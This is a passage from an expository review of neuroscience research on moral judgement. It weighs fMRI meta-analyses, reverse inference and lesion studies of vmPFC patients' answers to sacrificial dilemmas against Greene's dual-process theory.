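This comparison is weak evidence. Fu and colleagues used a 5% threshold at each voxel without correcting for the number of voxels tested, and relied on a minimum cluster size to limit false positives. The clusters that favoured dilemmas contained only 15 to 36 voxels. The two sets of studies also differed in other ways. Of the 30 dilemma contrasts, 28 used a first-person perspective, whereas 24 of the other 32 used a third-person one. All the dilemmas were unpleasant, but most of the other contrasts weren't purely unpleasant. When Fu and colleagues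 compared the dilemmas with only the unpleasant cases from the other group, no region favoured the dilemmas.

An older meta-analysis, Sevinc and Spreng's *Contextual and Perceptual Brain Processes Underlying Moral Cognition* (2014), divided the studies differently. It separated 22 studies in which volunteers made explicit moral judgements from 18 in which they only saw or read something morally charged, for example while deciding whether a photograph showed a living object. Both groups showed clusters of activity in the dmPFC, vmPFC, TPJ, posterior cingulate and temporal pole. Activity clustered more in the TPJ in the explicit-judgement studies, and more in the left amygdala and a visual region in the passive-viewing studies.

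Garrigan, Adlam and Langdon (2016), in *The neural correlates of moral decision-making*, separated 10 experiments in which people decided what they would do from 18 in which they evaluated something, usually another person's conduct. The right TPJ, one of the regions for thinking about other minds, formed a reliable cluster only when people made their own decisions. Garrigan and colleagues had expected such regions to matter more when people judged others. They suggest that people deciding what to do imagine how their act would affect others. They acknowledge that 10 experiments is too few to be confident, since the usual minimum for such a comparison is 15.

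The original analysis by Garrigan and colleagues found two small clusters in the vmPFC when people evaluated conduct. They then learned that an error in the ALE software had made its threshold for clusters unreliable. They reran the analysis with a repaired version and published the new results in *Corrigendum to "The neural correlates of moral decision-making"* (2017). Neither vmPFC cluster appeared in the new results. Fu and colleagues used the repaired software.

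The table also includes a fourth meta-analysis, *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response* (Ambrase, Müller and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 48 experiments on moral decisions alongside others on gambling.

| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Main clusters | vmPFC? | dlPFC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevinc and Spreng | 22 with explicit moral judgements | dmPFC, TPJ, posterior cingulate, temporal pole | Yes | Possibly (left middle frontal gyrus) |
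| Garrigan and colleagues, corrected | 18 evaluating conduct or statements | Medial frontal cortex, left TPJ, posterior cingulate, temporal pole | No | No |
| Garrigan and colleagues, corrected | 10 on people's own decisions | Medial frontal cortex, TPJ on both sides, precuneus | No | No |
| Ambrase and colleagues | 48 on moral decisions | dmPFC, left TPJ, precuneus, temporal pole | No | No |
| Fu and colleagues | 28 without a dilemma | dmPFC, TPJ, precuneus, temporal pole, orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate | Yes | No |
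| Fu and colleagues | 22 with dilemmas | dmPFC, TPJ, precuneus | No | No |

The rows agree on the dmPFC (or its neighbourhood), the TPJ and the precuneus or adjoining posterior cingulate. They agree much less on the vmPFC and the dlPFC, the two regions that matter most to the dual-process theory. The agreement is also weaker evidence than six rows suggest, because the meta-analyses draw on many of the same experiments. At least eight of the 22 dilemma articles that Fu and colleagues pooled used Greene's own stories or adaptations of them, so any flaw in those stories carries over into the pooled result.

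### The missing dlPFC

The dlPFC does not appear in these maps, although it should if people need deliberate control to resolve a dilemma. This is weaker evidence against Greene's dual-process theory than it looks. Most of the dilemma contrasts subtract activity during non-moral tasks from activity during moral dilemmas. If a non-moral task, such as choosing between two coupons, also takes deliberation, the subtraction removes the dlPFC from the result. The theory's prediction was about utilitarian answers compared with deontological ones, and none of the 30 dilemma contrasts makes that comparison. Fu and colleagues also had too few studies to analyse personal and impersonal dilemmas separately.

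The choice of control task also causes other problems. In three of the experiments that Garrigan and colleagues pooled, volunteers in the moral condition decided what a character should do, while those in the control condition recalled an answer they had learned beforehand, such as whether the character would go to the beach. The contrast therefore reflects the difference between deciding and remembering as much as that between moral and non-moral questions. Fu and colleagues pooled the same three experiments, which contributed 109 of the volunteers in their analysis.

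The dlPFC does appear in one of Fu and colleagues' follow-up analyses. For each cluster that favoured dilemmas, they searched a database of brain-scanning experiments on many topics for those that had activated the same spot. They found about 250 to 320 experiments for each spot, and the dlPFC was among the regions that those experiments also activated. This shows that the dlPFC often works alongside regions that respond to dilemmas, but not that volunteers used it to resolve the dilemmas, because most of the experiments in the database had nothing to do with morality.

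Ambrase and colleagues come closer to testing the theory. Besides the 48 experiments in the table, they pooled 20 experiments (458 people) that compared opposite moral *choices*, such as accepting and refusing a sacrifice, and found no significant clusters anywhere in the brain. The same method, applied to 32 experiments comparing risky and safe gambles, found clusters in the caudate nuclei, which lie deep in the brain and respond to reward, and on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

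That result is disappointing for anyone who hoped the 2004 finding would replicate widely, but it doesn't refute the finding. The 20 experiments included charitable giving and games about sharing money, and there is no particular reason to expect similar brain activity when people agree to push a man off a bridge and when they donate to charity. A proper test would pool only experiments that compared the two answers to high-conflict dilemmas, and there may not yet be enough of them.

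The gambling results also show that ALE can detect lateral frontal activity. Tasks involving risk or uncertainty produced clusters in the right middle frontal gyrus, part of which belongs to the dlPFC, and the moral tasks didn't. But the control conditions differ here too. In 41 of the 48 moral experiments the control task also required a decision, whereas more than half of the gambling experiments used something simpler, such as resting or pressing a button on cue. With a simpler control, more of the brain activity involved in making any decision remains in the result.

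### What activity in a region is evidence of

Fu and colleagues interpret their clusters by citing what other researchers have found the same regions to do. This is reverse inference, and Bayes' rule shows how much it can establish. For a region that researchers associate with emotion, the rule is

P(emotion | active) = P(active | emotion) × P(emotion) ÷ P(active)

The left-hand side is the probability that a task engaged emotion, given that the region was active. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the region is active in 80% of emotional tasks and in 50% of other tasks, and that before the scan the two kinds of task were equally likely. Then

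P(emotion | active) = (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.62

A count of tasks gives the same answer. If the region is active in 80 of 100 emotional tasks and 50 of 100 other tasks, then 80 of the 130 tasks that activate it, or about 62%, are emotional. Seeing activity in the region raises the probability that the task is emotional only from 50% to 62%, even though the region is active in most emotional tasks.

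Selectivity matters more than reliability here. If the region responded to every emotional task but also to 80% of other tasks, seeing it active would raise the probability to only 56%. If it responded to 80% of emotional tasks and just 10% of other tasks, the probability would rise to 89%. Psychologists who say that a region "is involved in emotion" are usually describing how often it responds to emotional tasks, but the inference also depends on how often it responds to other tasks.

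Three regions that usually respond together give little more evidence than one, so pointing to several at once, as Greene's team did in 2001, does little to solve this problem. With the invented figures above, three regions would raise the probability to about 80%, but only if they responded independently. Activity in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate and the TPJ tends to rise and fall together because they belong to what neuroscientists call the *default network*, which becomes more active when people turn their attention inwards, to remember, imagine or think about other people.

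In a 2006 article, Russell Poldrack applied Bayes' rule in this way to a database of published scans. His example was Broca's area, which textbooks link to language. Activity there raised the probability that a task involved language from an assumed 50% to about 69%.

In 2011 the philosopher Colin Klein applied similar reasoning to the moral studies. He argued that none of the cortical regions in Greene's scans is specific to emotion or to cognition, because each responds to a wide range of tasks of both kinds. In his view, moral decisions draw on a network that people use to imagine themselves in other situations and from other points of view.

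Later database searches mostly support Klein's first point. Ambrase and colleagues checked their four moral clusters against 7,937 studies. All four were associated with social cognition, the understanding of other people. The dmPFC and precuneus clusters were also associated with memory and emotion. So dmPFC activity during a dilemma could mean that volunteers are upset, remembering something, or wondering what the victim is thinking.

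Fu and colleagues face the same difficulty. They explain the dmPFC cluster in dilemmas as a sign that people detect and control conflict, which would fit Greene's account, but elsewhere they treat the dmPFC and TPJ as a system for thinking about other minds. When they compared the regions more strongly associated with dilemmas with a large collection of other brain maps, the terms they picked out as the best matches were "evaluation", "theory mind", "beliefs" and "mind", which supports the second explanation more than the first.

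The prior probability also matters. If there is already good reason to think that a task is upsetting, activity in a region that responds to upset adds some support. Measuring the mental process separately is better still. Shenhav and Greene's finding about the amygdala is firmer than the 2001 results because it links activity to how bad each act felt.

### Patterns within a region

The studies described so far measured whether a region as a whole is more active in one condition than another. Researchers can also test whether the pattern of activity across the region's voxels differs. Two kinds of story might produce the same average activity in the TPJ while activating different voxels within it.

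*Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions* (Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues, 2013) used this method to test whether the brain distinguishes intended from accidental harm. Volunteers read short stories in which someone harmed another person. In one, "you" either knew or didn't know about a cousin's peanut allergy. The researchers recorded the pattern of brain activity that each kind of story produced in four regions that people use to think about other minds. They checked whether the patterns for two sets of accident stories resembled each other more than they resembled the patterns for intentional harm.

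The patterns of activity differed between kinds of story, but only in the right TPJ. This result held in three experiments with 53 people in all, despite changes in the stories, the severity of the harm and the task. In the third experiment the volunteers answered factual questions and made no moral judgements, so the difference doesn't depend on being asked for one. The patterns were still mostly alike. Converted to ordinary correlations, their similarity was roughly 0.74 between stories of the same kind and 0.67 between stories of different kinds.

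The people whose patterns differed more also distinguished more sharply between accidental and intentional harms in their moral judgements. The correlation was 0.6, but with only 29 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

A fourth experiment tested 16 autistic adults. Like the other volunteers, they judged intentional harm worse than accidental harm, but they blamed accidents somewhat more than the others did. Their right TPJ patterns did not differ between intentional and accidental harm, although they did differ between harmful and neutral acts.

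The main worry is that a pattern can differ for reasons other than intent. Knowingly feeding peanuts to an allergic cousin is also stranger and more shocking than doing so by accident. Varying the stories across three experiments reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, since deliberate harm is usually more shocking in any story. A search of the whole brain, with no region chosen in advance, also missed the right TPJ when it included all 53 people. It found the region only among the 15 whose moral judgements distinguished most sharply between accidents and intentional harm. Other evidence also links the TPJ to intentions, since disrupting the region can make people rely less on intentions when they judge.

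Other researchers have asked whether different kinds of wrong produce different patterns of brain activity. *Moral foundations theory* holds that moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority, and that liberals and conservatives weigh them differently. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023), Frederic Hopp, with Sinnott-Armstrong and Weber, scanned 64 people as they judged short stories about violations of these concerns and about breaches of mere convention.

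On average, the moral stories engaged the regions people use to think about other minds, whichever concern was at stake. But each concern also produced its own pattern of activity across much of the cortex, and these patterns varied with the volunteers' politics. A computer program could identify from the scans which kind of wrong someone was judging. In an account published by UC Santa Barbara, where he led the study as a doctoral student, Hopp says the results reconcile the view that morality is one thing with the view that it is several.

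That reading seems fair, as long as a distinct pattern isn't taken to mean a distinct moral faculty. Stories about beatings and disloyalty bring different scenes to mind, so a program might tell them apart by subject matter. Successful decoding shows that a pattern contains information about the kind of story, but the brain could still use one general system to judge all of them.

### Small samples and the choices analysts make

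The median article that Fu and colleagues pooled had 23 volunteers, and the smallest had seven. Small studies miss many real effects, which makes the effects they do report less trustworthy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers test 100 possible effects, of which 20 are real, and accept a 5% risk of a false positive for each of the other 80. If their studies are large enough to detect 80% of real effects, they will report 16 real effects and 4 false ones. If their studies detect only 20%, they will report 4 real and 4 false, so half of the reported findings will be wrong. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the real effects they find, because an effect often passes the threshold only when noise happens to inflate it.

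Pooling studies helps separate real activation peaks from false ones, because real peaks should cluster while false ones scatter. It can't undo selective publication, but Fu and colleagues tested how many simulated studies with random peaks they could add before a cluster disappeared, and found their main clusters fairly robust.

Analysts also make many choices between the raw scan and the final map, including how much to smooth the data, how to correct for head movement, where to draw a region's borders and which threshold to use. In a 2020 study led by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one dataset, from 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On five of the hypotheses, between about a fifth and just over a third of the teams reported a significant effect. These teams had no stake in the outcome. A team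 working alone on its own theory has at least as much freedom to choose its analysis, and readers see only the one it settled on.

The same study gives some reason to trust meta-analysis. Many teams that disagreed about which results were significant had produced similar maps before applying their thresholds, and combining the maps revealed regions on which the teams agreed. So an isolated cluster in one study of moral judgement deserves little confidence, particularly if it is small, but the convergence across studies on the dmPFC, TPJ and precuneus is much more reliable.

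### No separate moral centre

All three of those regions also serve other functions, and Garrigan and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence for a uniquely "moral brain". The moral tasks that Ambrase and colleagues pooled shared no clusters of activity with the gambling tasks, more likely because moral dilemmas are about people and gambles are not than because morality has its own network. Hopp's study made a closer comparison, between moral wrongs and breaches of convention, and the extra activity for moral wrongs was still in regions that people use to understand one another.

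## Damage to the vmPFC and sacrificial dilemmas

Fu and colleagues pooled 22 articles on dilemmas and found no cluster of activation in the vmPFC, but people with damage to that region answer some dilemmas differently from other people. These findings are compatible because an injury can reveal a contribution that does not show up in a contrast between two conditions.

Studies of patients also provide evidence about causes, which became more important to the dual-process theory after the response-time evidence from 2001 failed. In his reply to McGuire and colleagues, Greene objected that they had dismissed three patient studies without good reason.

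### Six patients in Iowa

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six people who had suffered damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain as adults. Four had suffered a burst aneurysm (a weak, bulging stretch of artery), and the other two had had a tumour removed. The patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143 and averaged 106. Two had memory problems, and a third did poorly on tests of flexible thinking and self-control.

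Their emotional lives were much further from normal. When something moves or shocks people, they usually sweat slightly, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. Researchers use this *skin conductance response* to measure arousal. All six patients had impaired responses to pictures of disasters, mutilated bodies and nudes. A neuropsychologist who didn't know the team's hypotheses also rated each patient's empathy, embarrassment and guilt, using interviews and reports from relatives. Five of the six got the worst possible rating on all three.

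Koenigs and colleagues compared these patients with twelve healthy people and with twelve patients whose damage had spared the regions thought to matter for emotion, including the vmPFC and the amygdala. Everyone read 50 short stories adapted from Greene's set. Each ended with a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?", and people had 25 seconds to press yes or no.

The team also split the personal dilemmas into two groups, which it called *low-conflict* and *high-conflict*. In the eight low-conflict dilemmas, such as whether to abandon your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, everyone in the comparison groups refused, apart from one person in one dilemma. The comparison groups were divided on the other 13, such as the crying baby dilemma, and healthy people took longer to answer them.

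| Kind of story | Number | vmPFC patients compared with healthy people | vmPFC patients compared with other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Impersonal | 11 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Personal | 21 | Odds ratio 2.81 (p = 0.04) | Odds ratio 3.30 (p = 0.006) |
| High-conflict personal | 13 | Odds ratio 4.70 (p = 0.05) | Odds ratio 5.38 (p = 0.02) |
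| Low-conflict personal | 8 | All the patients refused every time | All the patients refused every time |

An odds ratio of 4.70 means that the patients' odds of accepting, which are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of refusing, were 4.70 times those of the comparison group. If 40% of healthy people accepted some sacrifice (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 4.70 gives odds of about 3.13, which corresponds to a probability of 3.13 ÷ 4.13, or 76%. In this example, the patients would be about 1.9 times as likely to accept, not 4.70 times. The effect is large, and it was also consistent. On each of the 13 high-conflict dilemmas, a larger share of the vmPFC patients accepted than of either comparison group.

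The two comparison groups did not differ from each other, which suggests that brain damage in general doesn't have this effect.

### From lost tissue to lost emotion

Koenigs and colleagues designed the study to test whether emotion helps to determine moral verdicts or only follows them. If it only follows them, losing it should leave every verdict unchanged. If it helps to determine them, people who lack it should accept more sacrifices in the emotional stories and answer the others normally. The patients showed the second pattern, and the team concluded that emotion is necessary for producing these judgements.

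The comparison groups provide fairly secure evidence that damage in or near the vmPFC changed the patients' answers. The evidence that it did so by dulling emotion is less direct, because all six patients had both the damage and the dulled emotion. The vmPFC also helps people to value options, and losing that function could change their answers too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test people with vmPFC damage whose emotions were intact.

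The pattern of answers across the stories supports an explanation based on emotion. Ten healthy people rated how emotional the proposed acts were on a scale from 1 to 7, and the personal ones averaged 5.9, compared with 3.0 for the impersonal ones. If the patients simply had trouble weighing options, they would probably also have answered the impersonal dilemmas and everyday choices oddly.

But the raters found the low-conflict acts just as emotional as the high-conflict ones, and the patients still rejected all the low-conflict acts. Apparently people don't need a normal emotional response to refuse to do something horrible. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fall back on explicit rules they still know, such as doing the most good overall and not harming people. An act that does harm and no good breaks both rules, so the patients refuse.

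This explanation accounts for the low-conflict answers better than the high-conflict ones. When someone can save many people by killing one, the two rules conflict, and it isn't clear why patients who rely on rules would so often follow the one about doing good. The explanation needs a further assumption, such as that the rule against harm normally gets most of its force from feelings.

The injury may also have changed what patients were willing to admit. Most people would feel awkward telling a researcher that they would smother a baby, but these patients had largely lost the capacity for embarrassment. They might have reached the same verdicts as everyone else and reported them more frankly, in which case the loss of emotion would have affected their reporting rather than their judgement. Their ordinary answers to the low-conflict stories count against this explanation, though perhaps those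 stories didn't lead them to any verdicts that other people would hide.

Koenigs and colleagues call the patients' pattern of answers abnormal, which means the answers are unusual but not necessarily wrong.

### The studies that followed

Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007), in *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, obtained much the same result in Italy in the same year. They gave personal, impersonal and non-moral dilemmas to seven patients with vmPFC damage and twelve healthy people. The patients were more willing than the healthy people to accept the personal violations, and accepted them faster. They answered the impersonal and non-moral dilemmas as the healthy people did. The study had no group of patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, so it can't show on its own that the location of the damage mattered.

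Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010), in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, filled that gap. They compared eight vmPFC patients with seven patients whose damage lay outside the frontal lobe and 18 healthy people. Everyone judged 15 dilemmas of each kind, and this time the question was whether the act was "appropriate". Moretto (2010), in the doctoral thesis *Cognitive and Affective Processes in Social Actions and Decisions*, gives the proportion of stories on which each group said yes:

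| Group | Personal | Impersonal | Non-moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC patients | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Patients with damage outside the frontal lobe | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Healthy people | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The figures for personal dilemmas understate the difference, because five of the 15 were low-conflict stories that almost nobody accepted. If we assume that everyone refused in those five, the vmPFC patients accepted about 89% of the ten high-conflict dilemmas (0.59 × 15 ÷ 10), and the healthy people about 48%. For impersonal dilemmas, the patients' rate of 0.53 falls between those of the two comparison groups, so there is no sign of a difference that a larger study would have confirmed. The Iowa study also found no significant difference, but its six patients might have been too few to reveal one.

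In *Harming Kin to Save Strangers*, Thomas, Croft and Tranel (2011) again tested patients in Iowa, using a wider range of high-conflict dilemmas. In some, the harm was indirect but fell on a member of the protagonist's own family. The protagonist was either the participant or somebody else. The vmPFC patients accepted more sacrifices than both healthy people and patients with other brain damage, whether the harm was direct or indirect and whoever the protagonist was. All the groups accepted more sacrifices when the protagonist was somebody else.

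The family dilemmas suggest that the vmPFC isn't specifically concerned with hands-on violence. Most people aren't too upset to divert a trolley towards a stranger, but they would be too upset to divert it towards their own daughter, and the patients' answers differ in cases like the daughter's as well. This supports Greene's decision to drop "me hurt you" as the test of an emotional dilemma. Ciaramelli and colleagues propose that the vmPFC normally discourages these acts through "anticipatory, self-focused" emotions, such as the guilt a person expects to feel. The stories about somebody else are harder to fit to this explanation, because the patients still answered differently even though someone judging a stranger's choice won't feel guilty about it afterwards.

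### Arousal before the answer

Koenigs and colleagues had measured their patients' emotional responses to pictures on a separate occasion, so it was an assumption that the patients also felt less while considering the dilemmas. Moretto and colleagues tested this by recording skin conductance from two fingertips while people read each story for 45 seconds and then answered.

Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere showed larger skin conductance responses while reading personal dilemmas when they went on to accept the proposed action than when they went on to refuse it. The vmPFC patients showed no such difference. The three groups looked alike on impersonal and non-moral stories. The key statistical test was whether this difference between the groups depended on the kind of story. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058), but met it after adjusting for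 resting skin conductance (p = 0.026).

Moretto interprets this using the *somatic marker hypothesis* of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who was also on the Iowa team. According to this hypothesis, bodily feelings mark options as good or bad before people consciously choose. The classic evidence comes from a gambling task in which healthy players begin to sweat just before they choose from a risky deck of cards, but vmPFC patients don't. On this interpretation, the arousal before a utilitarian answer is a warning that the patients don't get.

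However, healthy people were more aroused before accepting a sacrifice than before refusing one. If the arousal were a warning that stops people from accepting, it should be strongest when they refuse. The warning may occur only when someone starts to lean towards accepting, but then the arousal before they accepted would be a sign of a warning that failed to stop them.

Moretto and colleagues also looked at differences between healthy people. For each person they calculated

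index = (arousal before utilitarian answers − arousal before deontological answers) ÷ (the sum of the two)

A positive index means more arousal before utilitarian answers. People with a higher index gave fewer utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, with a correlation of −0.64. This seems to support the warning theory, though with 18 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to −0.85. But people who gave many utilitarian answers were more aroused before refusing than before giving those answers. People may be more aroused whenever they are about to give an answer that is unusual for them, which would match Greene's finding that habitual utilitarians were slower to give deontological answers.

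Moretto considers a related explanation, in which the arousal reflects mental effort. Other researchers have found that skin conductance rises just before people do something that takes a lot of control. This explanation would fit Greene's theory, in which healthy people have to make an effort to override their aversion and vmPFC patients don't. But it would mean that the recordings had measured the effort of overriding an emotion and not the emotion itself.

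The comparison also has the flaw that invalidated the 2001 response-time result. Utilitarian answers came almost entirely from the high-conflict stories, while deontological answers came from all 15, including the five in which almost everyone refused the proposed action. Part of the difference in arousal could therefore come from differences between the stories. So could part of the difference in response times among healthy people, who took 5.0 seconds to accept personal violations and 3.6 seconds to refuse them.

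The evidence on speed is weak in another way, because the results are mixed. Moretto says that the vmPFC patients approved personal violations faster than the control groups did, and the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018) treats quicker decisions as an established result. But in Moretto's data, the patients took 5.3 seconds to accept, slightly longer than healthy people. They were faster only than the other brain-damaged patients, who took 8.8 seconds. Ciaramelli and colleagues did find that their patients accepted faster than healthy people.

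### How firm the finding is

Koenigs, Ciaramelli and Moretto tested only 21 vmPFC patients between them, and some people may have taken part in both Italian studies, which shared two investigators. Thomas and colleagues worked in Iowa, where Koenigs and colleagues had found their patients, so much of the evidence comes from two research groups. In Koenigs and colleagues' 2007 study, one patient answering a dilemma differently would have changed the patients' acceptance rate on it by 17 percentage points. Their statistical method allows for each person answering many questions, but its usual form understates the uncertainty when there are only a few dozen people, so a result with p = 0.05 could stop being significant once this is corrected.

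However, the effect is large, and it appeared in both places with dilemmas that other people had written before anyone thought of testing these patients. It also remained when Koenigs and colleagues kept only the five dilemmas that Kahane and Shackel's philosophers had approved. It's unlikely to be a fluke, though its size is very uncertain.

Another worry is that the 2007 team sorted the dilemmas into high-conflict and low-conflict using the answers of the same controls they then compared with the patients. This kind of sorting often produces spurious effects, but here it probably biased the results against the team's findings. Every control had refused the low-conflict dilemmas, so the controls' acceptance rate was zero and any patient who accepted one would have created a difference. No patient accepted any of them. At least one control had accepted each high-conflict dilemma, which pushes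 the controls' rate up slightly and makes the patients' higher rate harder to show.

The labels are a bigger problem than the sorting. "High-conflict" means that people disagreed with one another and took longer to answer, which doesn't show that each of them felt torn between a calculation and an emotion. The clear difference between the two groups of stories is that the high-conflict ones offer some reason for the harm. A more cautious description of the result is that vmPFC patients reject pointless harm as firmly as other people do, but accept harm more readily when there is a reason for it.

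The wording of the question also matters. The Iowa study's "Would you?" asks people to predict their own behaviour, and a person can consistently say "I'd do it, and it would be wrong". If that study were the only evidence, one could reasonably say that it hadn't tested moral judgement at all. Moretto's question, about whether the act was appropriate, is closer to a verdict, and the patients still differed. But the two kinds of question aren't interchangeable. In a 2013 study of 240 healthy people led by Sébastien Tassy, the victim's closeness to the person answering affected what people said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. So results from dilemmas about relatives are likely to depend on which question researchers ask.

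Finally, "vmPFC damage" is a loose description. Researchers disagree about the region's borders, and the injuries themselves also vary. In a review of studies of these patients, Schneider and Koenigs (2017) note that one patient's injury can cover several areas and that two patients' injuries may overlap only partly. All eight of Moretto's patients had suffered a burst aneurysm, and their damage extended into the rostral anterior cingulate and the basal forebrain, a deeper area that supports memory and attention. They also made more errors than both comparison groups on the Stroop task.

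The patients' poor performance on the Stroop task matters for the dual-process theory because Greene's team had used that task as their model of how people override an automatic response. The patients were worse than average at overriding such responses, yet they gave more of the utilitarian answers that supposedly require it. The theory can explain this only if the patients had no automatic response to override, which is what Greene says about them.

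### Lost compassion or lost resistance

Researchers who accept that emotion explains the patients' answers still disagree about which emotion the patients have lost and what its loss shows. The disagreement began with another experiment, in which Koenigs and his Iowa colleague Daniel Tranel had vmPFC patients play the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept the proposal or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. But most people reject very unequal offers because they feel insulted, and the vmPFC patients rejected them even more often than healthy people did.

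Damage to the vmPFC makes people look coldly calculating in sacrificial dilemmas but hot-headed in the ultimatum game. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008), a review, concludes that no simple explanation in terms of altered emotional responsiveness covers both results. It points out that the ultimatum game involves real money, while the dilemmas have no consequences for anyone. Koenigs and colleagues, who anticipated the problem, say that vmPFC patients usually have blunted feelings but lose their temper when someone provokes them, and that a hypothetical story about other people doesn't provoke anyone.

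Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007), in *Moral judgments, emotions and the utilitarian brain*, took the two results as a challenge to the dual-process theory. One of their two objections concerned anatomy. Greene's team had linked utilitarian answers to the front part of the dlPFC, and Moll and de Oliveira-Souza argued that the Iowa patients' injuries extended into it. If that area produces utilitarian answers, the patients should have given fewer of them.

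The other objection was that the theory sets reason against emotion, although the patients had lost only some emotions. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza think that *prosocial* feelings such as guilt and compassion need the vmPFC and the neighbouring tip of the frontal lobe, while anger and indignation depend on areas further to the side. A patient who lost only the prosocial feelings would feel little for the man on the footbridge but would still resent a stingy offer, so one injury could explain both experiments. In *When Morality Is Hard to Like*, published in Scientific American, they add that the vmPFC responds when people look at a picture of a hungry child, and that its front part is active when people give money to charity. Giving to charity is both emotional and good for overall welfare, so they don't think emotion and utilitarian choice are naturally opposed.

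Greene replied in the same issue of the journal, in a letter titled *Why Are VMPFC Patients More Utilitarian?* As Quinlan and Cohen recount it, he argued that the important damage was to the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and that it had removed the patients' emotional reaction to the personal dilemmas. On his account, the patients then had no conflict to resolve, so they didn't need the front part of the dlPFC. They could do the utilitarian reasoning with a part further back, which was intact. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza disagreed in *Response to Greene* (2007). They maintained that this more posterior part supports working memory and general control and has no special connection with utilitarian judgement. They also noted that the 2004 scans hadn't linked it specifically to utilitarian answers in the difficult cases.

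Quinlan and Cohen regard Greene's reply as an example of a theory that can absorb any result. That's somewhat unfair, since the theory directly predicts that damage dulling emotion should produce more utilitarian answers, and the patients gave them. But the anatomical half of the reply was an adjustment, and it weakened the evidence the patients provide for the theory. If they reached utilitarian answers without overriding anything, their answers are evidence that emotion supports refusing, but not for the other half of the dual-process theory, that acceptance requires control.

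Greene's later work complicates his side of the argument. In his study with Shenhav, the vmPFC combined the emotional assessment with the assessment of consequences. The Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage* describes the theory as implying that decisions become more utilitarian when the vmPFC processes the amygdala's response. If so, losing the region should make people less utilitarian, but the patients in Iowa and Italy were more utilitarian. The account could still be right if, without the vmPFC, the emotional assessment no longer affects the decision but the number of lives still does. But then something other than the vmPFC must be able to produce a verdict from the number of lives. In 2014 Hu and Jiang still described the region's precise function as underspecified, and cited both sides of the 2007 exchange.

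### What would tell the two accounts apart

The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Both sides say that the patients lack a feeling that normally counts against killing one person to save several, so both predict more utilitarian answers to dilemmas like the footbridge. Testing patients on more dilemmas of that kind therefore won't show which side is right. Measuring skin conductance won't either, because it detects arousal but not whether the person feels guilt, pity or alarm.

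A better test would vary the number of people saved. On Greene's account, the patients' reasoning about consequences is intact and now largely unopposed, so they should be much more willing to kill one person to save five hundred than to save two. On Moll and de Oliveira-Souza's account, the patients have lost compassion, and it would be odd if they had lost it only for the victim. If they also care less about the people who would be saved, the number saved should matter less to them.

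Researchers could also use cases where compassion favours breaking a rule, such as telling a comforting lie to a dying man. If patients with vmPFC damage have lost compassion, they should be less willing than other people to tell the lie. If they have lost only their alarm at the thought of violence, they should answer like everyone else, because the lie involves no violence. If Greene is right about what the posterior dlPFC does, people with damage there should give fewer utilitarian answers, whereas Moll and de Oliveira-Souza would expect only a general difficulty with demanding tasks.

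The limited evidence on which feeling is missing favours Moll and de Oliveira-Souza's view. Moretto cites a 2009 study of economic games in which vmPFC patients were unusually insensitive to guilt. *Cold or calculating?* also favours their view, because it linked low empathic concern to a region within what Schneider and Koenigs call the vmPFC. But Greene could accept all of this and say that the resistance to pushing consists of guilt and pity.

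## How people with frontal damage judge intentions and treat others

If damage to the vmPFC takes away guilt and pity, it should change much more than people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas about trolleys and crying babies. Neurologists had seen wider changes decades before anyone tested patients with this damage on such dilemmas.

### Knowing the rules without following them

The best-known modern case is a man researchers call EVR. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) recounts his history. Before surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes, he was happily married with two children and a leader in his community. The operation damaged the underside and lower inner surface of both lobes, and his personality changed. When neurologists published his case in 1985, he had been failing to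 meet his responsibilities at home and at work for eight years. His intelligence was superior, so people had assumed he was malingering.

Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio found in 1991 that EVR still knew how people are supposed to behave and could reason with that knowledge when given problems in words. Neurologists in Iowa have since reported the same of other patients injured as adults. They suggest that these patients know the relevant rules but lack the feelings that would normally bring those rules to mind and give them weight in real situations.

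Sacrificial dilemmas are posed in words, and nobody gets hurt if a patient answers badly, so these patients' answers may look more normal than their behaviour in daily life.

### Failed attempts to harm

The dilemmas that Koenigs and colleagues used in 2007 force a choice between two bad options. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, used more ordinary stories without dilemmas. For example, a woman might put a white powder in a friend's coffee. The story has four versions, because she may believe the powder is sugar or poison, and it may actually be either. The team gave 24 such stories to nine patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, seven patients with damage elsewhere and eight healthy people. Each person read one version of each story and rated the act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

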